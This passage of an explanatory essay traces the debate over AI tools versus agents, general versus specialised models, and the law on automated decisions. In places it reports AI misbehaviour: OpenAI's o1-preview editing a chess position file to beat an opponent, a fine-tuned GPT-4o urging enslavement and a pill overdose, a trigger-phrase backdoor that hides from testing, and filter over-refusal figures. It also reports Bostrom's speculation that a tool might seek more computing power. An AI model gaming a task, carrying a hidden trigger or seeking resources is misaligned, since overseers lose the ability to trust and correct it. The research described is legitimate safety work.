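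Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misunderstand the question and put the wrong answer first, but he argued that it would have no reason to trick anyone. A route planner, for example, scores routes and not the driver's reaction to them. He also answered the objection that a planner needs data and that gathering data is itself an action. He replied that a tool could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. Its makers could later let it skip particular steps of human review, once experience in the field had shown that the steps worked as intended.

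The other objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before a rival did. Karnofsky thought that a programmer this reckless would not apply a theory of Friendliness either. The remedy would be security measures that prevent people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair answer to the institute, but it means that a safe tool is not enough unless somebody also stops other people from changing its second step.

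### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, accepted that a planner that only gives advice might turn out to be the best design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's leading theorist, denied that it was an easy one. Karnofsky had sketched a program that checks every possible action and reports the best. But even a route planner cannot check every route, so it needs shortcuts. One standard method, called A*, extends the partial route with the lowest value of

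time so far + *w* × estimated time remaining

If *w* is 1 and the estimates are never too high, the method finds the fastest route. With a larger *w*, it usually finds an answer sooner, but guarantees only that the route takes no more than *w* times as long as the fastest one. If *w* is 1.5, the woman who could have reached the airport in 27 minutes might get a route that takes 40. The advice therefore depends on the shortcut as well as the objective. A planner for every kind of problem would use far more complicated shortcuts.

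Yudkowsky argued that a planner able to outdo people would also need abilities that deserve caution. Computer scientists took about 30 years to write a program that could solve any position of Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. Nobody could have found those solutions by ordinary planning, so people had to study the mathematics of the cube and invent a better method. A machine that improved on such results would have to do original research and write its own programs, even if it only printed the answer at the end.

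The reporting step has its own difficulties. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a machine prints a DNA sequence and reports that the resulting protein will cure cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm this by reasoning. Programmers could instruct the machine to make its reports understandable and accurate, but Yudkowsky repeated a reader's example of how this could go wrong. A machine asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease tells a patient that death is certain. The patient gives up and dies, so the machine has eliminated the disease at no cost with a report that was clear and correct.

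Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, had similar doubts. In *Tools versus agents*, a machine asked to prevent human suffering produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. A person can easily reject the first. But Armstrong thought a tool was only slightly safer than an agent, because it is hard to make a machine describe its plans clearly enough for people to notice the flaws.

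These arguments are most convincing when applied to plans that people have to accept or reject as a whole. The biologists who cannot follow the reasoning about a protein can still make a little of it and test it on cells, and the woman can turn round if her route looks bad. When a plan can be carried out in small, reversible stages, people can learn from the results even if they do not understand the reasons for it. An agent could be made to work in stages too, but a tool requires people to act at each stage, which gives them a chance to stop.

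Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software normally gives advice and waits. Computers reallocate memory without human approval, and cars adjust the fuel mixture or correct a skid the same way. Trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. He wrote that people notice the programs that wait for their input, but most code runs without it because getting human advice takes too much time or effort, or the advice adds too little. He observed that AI programmers were more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" doing Google Maps.

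### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom went through the options more systematically in *Superintelligence* (2014). Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a guide for a group reading the book, summarises his categories. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts by itself in pursuit of goals that may be long-term. Bostrom treated tools separately, as systems that nobody designed to pursue goals at all. Applied to the journey to the airport, the differences might look like this:

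| What the system does | Category | What people gain | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows three routes on a map | Tool or oracle | Advice they can compare and reject | Time spent choosing |
| Speaks each turn as the driver reaches it | Tool or oracle | Attention for the road | Sight of the other routes |
| Drives to an address and stops | Genie | Free hands and faster braking | Control of each turn and manoeuvre |
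| Runs a fleet of taxis to earn money | Sovereign | Work that needs no instructions | A decision about each journey |

The boundaries are less firm than they appear in the table. Bostrom saw only a fine line between genies and sovereigns, and a member of the reading group classed satellite-navigation assistants as genies and self-driving cars as sovereigns. Bostrom also pointed out that the systems could more or less imitate one another. An oracle can write instructions for somebody to follow, and a sovereign can decide to answer questions. He did not think oracles were clearly the safest, because an oracle that works perfectly gives great power to whoever asks the questions.

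A genie can describe its plan before acting, which seems to restore some of the control the driver gave up. Grace doubted that this would help much if the machine had the wrong model of what people value. The car might announce "27 minutes by the back streets" without mentioning the school, because its objective gives schools no weight. A preview helps when the machine has identified something as possibly important but is uncertain how people will feel about it. The woman with the map had an advantage here because she knew the neighbourhood.

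Bostrom argued that a tool with a powerful enough search can cause trouble even if nobody gave it a goal. He described an experiment in which a program looked for a circuit that would produce a regular oscillating signal, varying the circuits at random and keeping those that scored well. The winning design used the tracks of its circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. This met the stated criterion in a way no engineer had considered. A person reviewing the result may catch such a surprise, but only if it is visible in the report.

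Bostrom added that a sophisticated program might plan how to search. It could work out that more computing power would improve its answer, and then try to obtain some. The program would then be acting as an agent, although its user had only told it to find a solution. The circuit experiment does not support this part of the argument, because that program did not plan and could not reach anything beyond its test equipment.

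### Why agents might win

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous American essayist, argued in 2016 that the choice between tools and agents would not last long, because agents would be more profitable and more intelligent than tools.

The economic half of his case starts from the time it takes to ask a person for approval. If a machine takes one second to plan an action and a person takes nine seconds to approve it, together they manage 360 actions an hour, while the machine alone would manage 3,600. If engineers make the machine ten times faster, the pair improves only to about 396 an hour, while the machine alone reaches 36,000. As the machine gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay. On the road, the delay is also dangerous. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres in the 1.5 seconds a passenger might take to approve its braking.

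Google's data centres went through this change. In 2016 a system from DeepMind, which Google owned, recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018 the two companies announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly. The operators had found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. A separate local system checked each instruction against safety limits, and the operators could take back control at any time.

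Branwen also argued that a system learns better if it can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiments to run. A route planner that only receives records of past journeys may never detect that the coast road is now faster, because hardly anyone takes it. A planner that controls some cars can send a few of them that way and time the trip. Everyone's later routes improve, but some passengers may arrive late because they were part of an experiment, perhaps without knowing it.

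Karnofsky's tool could recommend the same experiment and wait for permission, which keeps the decision with people but brings back the delay. It is also unclear how much a system gains from choosing its own data when a company already holds records of millions of journeys, since other cars have already encountered most of what a single car needs to know.

### Drexler's services

By 2019 a whole field was working on the Singularity Institute's concern. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Eric Drexler's new report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, lists research groups at Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI. Drexler (2019), an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology who was then at Oxford, argued that people could have machines that together did everything without building one machine that did everything. He expected companies to supply more and more separate services, such as translation,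 design or medical advice, and services for developing further services, which together might eventually cover every task. He called this "comprehensive AI services".

In Drexler's view, a self-driving car is a bundle of services for perception, planning and guidance. Its maker can collect data from millions of miles of driving a day, train and test the next version, and send it to every car. Drexler uses this example to answer the argument that agents learn better. The learning can take place in a development system separate from the cars, which do not change themselves between updates.

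Drexler distinguished what a system knows from what it does. A translation service might improve by learning chemistry, history and psychology, but it uses this knowledge only to turn one text into another. It has no long-term aim that more money or computing power would help it achieve. For the same reason, he thought that AI could speed up AI research without any machine that rewrites itself. Researchers could automate one task after another, as they were already doing with the search for better network designs.

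Drexler also had an answer to the fear that a clever adviser would manipulate people. In the earlier example, a driver would save three minutes by passing the school. Suppose half of all drivers accept this route when the program mentions the school, and nine in ten accept it when the program does not. A program trained to maximise the average time its users save will learn to leave out the school, since that raises the average from 1.5 minutes to 2.7. A program trained to predict how long each route will take *if* the driver follows it scores no better by leaving out the school. Drexler admitted that competition might still favour the more appealing message.

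Branwen's strongest argument concerned competition, and in response Drexler separated fast decisions from strategic ones. A self-driving car has to brake without asking its owner, but the owner loses little by taking a minute to decide where to go. A government or company could also automate a great deal and still have time to consider its main aims. Drexler did not think this made AI services harmless, because they could strengthen malicious people or help somebody build the dangerous agent he considered unnecessary.

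The main objection to Drexler is that dividing work among separate services can make a system less capable and more expensive. If a perception service sends a planning service only the fact that there is a pedestrian ahead, the planning service lacks the information that she is looking at her phone. A single network that connects the cameras to the steering could use that detail. A system trained on many kinds of work may also use what it learned from one kind in another, and a company may find it cheaper to maintain one large system than a thousand small ones. Competition would then push companies to merge their services.

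Drexler thought his model could accommodate some merging. A car controlled by a single network, for example, still only drives. Work made up of interdependent tasks, such as running a business, is a harder case. It needs a coordinator, and if that coordinator is a machine pursuing a long-term aim, the combination of services may behave much like the general agent Drexler wanted to avoid, even if every part is limited. He left for further study the conditions under which a collection of services would start to behave like an agent.

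### How the predictions fared

The first widely used chatbots seemed to support Karnofsky's argument. They could discuss almost anything but took no action beyond replying, a combination that many people who worried about agents had not expected. But Karnofsky relied on developers being able to replace "carry out the action" with "report it", and they can just as easily change it back. Companies soon connected the same models to web browsers, files and programming tools. By 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all selling agents that wrote a program, ran it, read the errors and tried again.

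These agents closely match what Nilsson forecast in 1995. A general model decides what to do and uses a search engine, a calculator or a compiler for the parts that each does best.

Branwen was right about the economic pressure, although businesses outside software responded more slowly than programmers. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39 per cent said theirs were experimenting with them. His argument about learning has a more mixed record. Language models got most of their breadth from text that people had collected for them, but their later gains in mathematics and programming owed much to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes and failures.

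Bostrom's warning about unintended solutions also found support. In early 2025 Palisade Research, an American safety group, told several language models to beat a much stronger chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that recorded where the pieces stood, to put its opponent in a losing position. It could do this because the researchers had given it access to the computer as well as to the game, whereas a model that could only suggest moves would have lost.

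Drexler's account fits self-driving cars well. By April 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in driverless cars. These cars take fast and irreversible actions, so they are agents by Karnofsky's definition, but the passenger chooses the destination and the system only drives. Drexler's account fits office work less well, because a single model now translates, writes programs and drafts contracts. He had foreseen that a limited service might need broad knowledge, but companies had little reason to sell that knowledge for one task at a time.

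Users have also relaxed their oversight gradually. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its programming agent let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They had moved from approving actions to watching for trouble. This resembles the relaxation Karnofsky had described, with users as well as makers deciding which reviews to drop. Watching for trouble suits programming, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. It works less well in a driverless car, where a passenger watching just as closely may notice a mistake too late to brake.

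## How general-purpose models changed the choice, 2020 to 2026

Drexler's separate services would have built up broad competence from parts designed for particular jobs. Developers instead trained the language models behind the new agents on one task, predicting text, and found out afterwards what else the models could do.

### One task, many abilities

A language model reads the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training program then looks at the word that really came next. If the model had given that word a probability of *p*, the penalty is

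−log₂ *p*

The penalty is 1 for a probability of 1/2 and 6 for a probability of 1/64. The training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of words.

This objective is as simple as a bottle count, but the texts cover everything people write about. Knowing some Danish lowers the penalty after "the Danish word for bread is". Being able to add helps after "317 + 254 =", and having worked out who did it helps in the last chapter of a detective story. A model can memorise some of this, but most sums and stories are new to it, so learning a method that works on unfamiliar ones lowers the penalty more than memorising does.

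OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested how well GPT-3 could perform different tasks without any change to its weights. The model had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. The researchers described each task in the prompt, sometimes with examples. Given a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, GPT-3 would continue with the French translation.

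When adding two three-digit numbers, GPT-3 was right 34 per cent of the time with no example in the prompt, 66 per cent with one, and 80 per cent with more. A search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 such sums, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. But it had not fully learned to add, since it got only about 9 per cent of five-digit sums right.

Samuel had to choose features for checkers, and MYCIN's developers had to write rules about bacteria. GPT-3's developers did nothing comparable for French or arithmetic. Users chose the subject in the prompts they typed, and they continued to do so after later training made such models much better at following instructions and at long reasoning.

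That changed what limiting a system's scope would require. MYCIN could not write a contract because nobody had given it rules for contracts, whereas a developer who wants to keep a language model out of law has to remove or block an ability it already has. Legislators ran into the same difficulty with the EU's AI Act, which began as a proposal about particular uses and gained separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

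### Specialised and general systems at the same work

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised programs on that year's problems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry, while AlphaProof was trained on millions of problems and wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. After people translated the problems into formal language, the programs solved four of them and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total.

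In 2025 general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read and answered the questions in English within the contestants' time limit. The comparison with the previous year is inexact, because the difficulty of the problems varies and DeepMind had given its model a collection of good solutions and some advice on Olympiad problems. Still, specialised programs lost their lead within a year in contest mathematics, which should have suited them particularly well because it has fixed rules and definite answers.

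Specialised systems have kept more of their lead in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is useful only for work on molecules, predicts that shape from the chain. Its designers built biological knowledge into it. For instance, it compares the chain with related chains from other species, because positions that change together during evolution often touch in the folded protein. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, its median score was 92.4 out of 100.

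On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five human proteins. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs attached to their targets, 18 of them to the same one.

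GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, but a specialised model chose the amino acids that should fold into them, and two others filtered the candidates before the laboratory made any. The hit rate of 10.9 per cent therefore reflects the combined work of four models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese report, compares this with the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The two tests shared three of their five targets, but different laboratories ran them, so the comparison is only rough.

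The computer tests in OpenAI's report gave mixed results:

| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Design a protein around a required structural feature | 43.7% met both criteria (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predict how a small molecule fits into a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a protein's shape from its amino acids, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.38 (best unreleased model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

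GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the first task. On the last, which is AlphaFold's task, the general model was nowhere near.

OpenAI acknowledged that memory might explain some of the scores, because the structures in the tests were public. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, describes a test of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 that checked for memorisation, and concludes that such models recall structures more than they work them out. This may not matter to a biologist who wants the shape of a well-studied protein, but it matters a great deal when the protein is new. The laboratory results are harder to explain by memory because the designs were new, although the specialised models deserve part of the credit.

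### The proofs of late 2026

In mathematics, general models went from school problems to some of the most famous open questions in little more than a year. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's general language model. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

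Three days later Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. It shows that no formula-like procedure with a manageable number of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent of a large table of numbers. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a research version of Claude, used internally at Anthropic, produced the proof, the paper and the Lean version, and that the company's researchers helped to improve the presentation. This was a version of a general model, but customers could not use it. OpenAI released its own proof the same day.

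The clearest case, though a less famous one, is a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. Three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, published the method after working with GPT-6.2 Astra, an ordinary product that also drafts emails. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes them as writing that Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

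OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, dated 4 December, is harder to classify. The conjecture held that a four-dimensional space with the overall form of a sphere must also be a standard sphere for the purposes of calculus. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture*, attributes the work to "an unreleased AI model", which could be a general model, one specialised in mathematics, or a general model with extensive extra training in mathematics.

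Nearly all of this work used Lean, a specialised program that checks proofs according to fixed rules but cannot find them. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that, after Alpöge's announcement, independent mathematicians ran several Lean checkers on the 17 million lines of code. Nilsson's picture of a general program that uses specialised ones as tools fits these results better than the idea of a contest between the two kinds.

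General-purpose models also had abilities that people who wanted help with mathematics did not need. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra set records in mathematics and science, and also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5 per cent. Careful reasoning and good programming are useful for both mathematics and attacking software, so a company that improves these skills for mathematicians may also improve them for attackers.

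### Making a general model narrow

The easiest way to narrow a general model is to restrict its use without changing the model itself. A bank can instruct a chatbot to discuss only accounts, filter the messages it receives and check its replies, but the model keeps its other abilities. OpenAI used such filters on GPT-5.6 and reserved the most sensitive abilities in biology and cybersecurity for trusted users. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, with the biology filters switched off, the model scored higher on three of four knowledge tests than any model the biosecurity group had tested before.

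Filters also block harmless requests. Suppose 100 of every 10 million requests are dangerous, and a filter stops 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the rest. It will stop 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, many of them probably from biologists. Special access for trusted users reduces the number of harmless requests blocked, but somebody then has to decide whom to trust. If the model's weights leak, or the company publishes them, anyone with a copy can run the model without the filter.

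Developers can instead keep a subject out of the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had filtered material useful for biological weapons. Filtering did not lower the models' scores on unrelated tests. When the researchers trained them further on up to 300 million tokens about the subject, the filtered models resisted learning it much better than models protected only after training. But they could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model with a search engine may be able to find and use what its developers left out.

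It is also unclear how well filtering would work on much larger models. A model learns about a particular virus from documents that a filter can recognise, but it learns the general skill of planning experiments from all kinds of documents. Removing all of those would make the model much worse.

Removing knowledge after training is more convenient, because the developer can start with a finished model, but it is also easier to undo. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used existing methods to make models forget a set of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the others. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy. Because the facts were unrelated, relearning some should not have brought back the others if the knowledge had gone, so the methods had mostly hidden it.

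The other choice is to build a smaller model for one job. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4b micro for protein engineering in a project with the company Retro Biosciences. Larger versions trained on more data did predictably better, much as general language models do. A user cannot get a blackmail letter out of such a model as easily as out of a full chatbot, if at all. But OpenAI started from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, a general model, so even this specialized model depended on a general one. A law against general models would have ruled out building it that way, but it would not have prevented AlphaFold.

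A narrow model can also be dangerous. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) took a drug-design program that penalised toxic molecules and changed it to reward them, without making it any more general. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more poisonous.

### Narrow training with broad effects

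Many companies specialise a general model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of the work they want. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found a case where fine-tuning had substantial effects outside that kind of work.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics, politics or the treatment of people. They then asked the model unrelated open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. A second model scored the answers, and the researchers counted those with very low scores as misaligned.

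On eight questions the researchers had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model wrote that AI should enslave people, and suggested that a bored user take a dangerous dose of pills. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, it gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

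Training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Training on the same insecure code also did not have this effect when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, where supplying it involved no deception. These comparisons suggest that the model had learned something like a habit of harming the user, which applied outside programming too.

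In another version, the flawed code appeared only when the request contained a trigger phrase. After training, the model often gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present, but did so less than 0.1 per cent of the time without it. A company that tested this model without knowing the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the numbers inside models as they processed prompts before and after narrow fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted these numbers in partly the same directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions. The researchers also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Training on a narrow set of examples does not by itself prevent changes in other behavior, and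 the change that fits the examples most easily may be a broad one.

The problem may be fairly easy to repair once somebody notices it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, largely reversed it by training on a few hundred harmless examples. The 20 per cent figure came from deliberately bad data and hand-picked questions, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong. The finding still counts against the idea that a general model trained for one job can be treated as a specialised system. Testing only the insecure-code model's coding would have missed the advice about pills.

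### Testing a system without a fixed purpose

Some critics had doubted from the start that anyone could measure general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares the field's leading tests to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world, but its rooms hold only assorted objects, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

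Raji and colleagues' complaint was about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. In the usual version of ImageNet, for example, a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, about 120 of them dog breeds. A high score shows that the program is good at sorting photographs into those categories, but not that it can see in any general sense. Adding more categories would not settle the matter, because nobody has a list of everything there is to see. The researchers did not object to tests of a defined task.

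The record since then partly supports them. Success at Olympiad problems turned out to be a good sign of success in research mathematics, which their argument gave little reason to expect. But the protein results are an example of what they warned about. Someone who knew only that a general model scored 93 per cent at fitting molecules into proteins might reasonably have trusted it to predict a protein's shape, and would have been badly wrong.

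In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres applied a similar argument to safety. They wrote that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI. They urged researchers to work on defined tasks for which people can develop safety procedures. The paper also traces the wish to build AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, but the argument about testing does not depend on that history.

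Parnas had said much the same about missile defence, where nobody could write down what the software had to do. The difficulty is greater in one way for a general chatbot, because its users keep finding new uses for it. The insecure-code experiment is strong evidence for Gebru and Torres on this point, because the model failed in a subject with no obvious connection to the one its trainers had worked on.

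One reply is that companies rarely deploy a model for everything at once. Bender (2026) argues that the systems people call AI are separate and purpose-built, even when some of them share components. That claim is too strong for Astra, which is one model with many uses, but it fairly describes many products built on such models. A hospital can test one of those products on diagnosis without first settling whether the underlying model is safe in every conceivable use. The hospital would still be exposed to failures that its test cases did not include.

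The mathematicians have a better reply, but it works for few subjects. They do not need to trust Claude, because Lean can check what it produces. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that none of the AI results with Lean proofs had needed to be retracted, while several of those without had been. OpenAI found two proofs of its Poincaré result and gave only one in Lean. The other uses earlier work by the mathematician Morrison (2026), who joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that "maybe it is nonsense!" and started a project to check it. No comparable checker exists for a diagnosis or a custody decision, and a biologist has to make a new protein to test it.

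When nobody can check each answer, it matters a great deal whether a system does the same work equally well every time. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) tested this by having models deal with simulated customers according to a company's rules. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 per cent of its attempts at the retail tasks, but it completed fewer than 25 per cent of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts. Models have improved greatly since then, but an average success rate still hides this kind of inconsistency.

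If the attempts had been independent, each with a 61 per cent chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2 per cent. The real figure was much higher, so the model must have been dependable at some tasks and poor at others. A shop could find out which tasks the model did dependably, give it only those, and have staff handle the rest. The maker of a public chatbot cannot do this nearly as well, because it does not choose what people will ask.

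## Decisions reserved for people in law, medicine, government and war, 1978 to 2026

In the 1970s, when government computers mostly stored and compared files, legislators began to limit the role of machines in decisions about people's freedom, money or health.

### From French files to a German credit score

In March 1974 *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a French government plan to link the state's files on its citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's behaviour on an automatically produced profile of that person. Officials and private firms could use these profiles, but not as the only basis for such judgements.

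For officials and firms, this was an authority limit. For courts it came close to a domain limit, because a judge could not consider the profile at all. French law still contains the rule for courts, in slightly different words. Since 2018, French officials have been able to automate some decisions completely, but the Constitutional Council ruled that year that they could not rely solely on algorithms able to revise their own rules without the control and approval of the people responsible.

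The EU adopted the weaker version, the one for officials and firms, in its 1995 data protection directive. The rule is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human look at the case.

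The word "solely" leaves room for evasion, since a bank could pay somebody to click "approve" on whatever the computer recommends. European regulators have advised that a reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the result. But a decision can also escape the rule when two organisations share it, as a German case showed.

SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, called the weights a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank did not know the weights either, so it could not have explained the score. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that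 referred the case had found that banks refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a low score.

Under the ruling, whether a decision counts as automated depends on how people use the machine's output, not on who signs the letter. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score in effect determines the outcome. If it refuses 60 because its staff also examine incomes and savings, that is much less clear, and the court set no threshold.

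Some governments have since moved to loosen restrictions on automated decisions. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can contest them, and keeps the old restriction mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

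### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, however accurate the program is, such as predicting that somebody will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. The list of high-risk uses is much longer and includes marking exams, choosing job applicants, assessing claims for benefits, and helping judges to interpret facts and law. Companies may sell systems for these purposes, but must test and document them and design them so that people can oversee them.

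Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, reverse its output and stop it. Before anyone acts on a match from a system that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, two competent people normally have to confirm it separately. A system that only does preparatory work for a person's assessment can fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. The exception for profiling matters because, as the SCHUFA case showed, a preparatory score can largely determine the final decision.

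The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models depend on the models' capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Every developer has to document its model and summarise its training data. Developers face further duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

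6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The formula measures the computation used in training, not the range of tasks a model can do, so a more efficient model could do more and still fall below the threshold, though the Commission can designate such a model anyway. These rules do not prohibit anyone from building a general system.

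In 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament passed on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

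The Omnibus also banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate sexual images of children. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). On that date the Act's duties for general-purpose models also applied, but its requirement of human oversight did not. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticised the changes for the opposite reason to most critics of the delay, because she thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she called the changes more cosmetic than real and wrote that Brussels had only bought itself time.

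### Therapy

Weizenbaum had wanted to keep computers out of psychotherapy no matter how well they performed. In March 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built on a generative language model and trained on dialogues that therapists had helped to write. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 could use Therabot and the other 104 were on a waiting list.

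After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among people using Therabot and 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. Therabot's advantage across the three conditions was between 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists consider moderate to large, and it persisted at eight weeks. Users rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

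The trial included two of the three groups that D'Amato had suggested in 1977 but left out the third, people who saw a therapist. It cannot separate the effect of the program's advice from the effect of finally getting some attention. Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something the program should not have written, such as medical advice. These interventions were few for 106 people, but they are the cases in which an unsupervised program could do the most harm.

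In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy by requiring that a licensed professional conduct any therapy offered to the public. Therapists can use AI for paperwork, but they cannot let it talk to clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation can bring a $10,000 fine. In 1976 McCarthy had asked only that a therapy program pass the usual medical tests, but the Illinois law makes no exception for programs that pass them.

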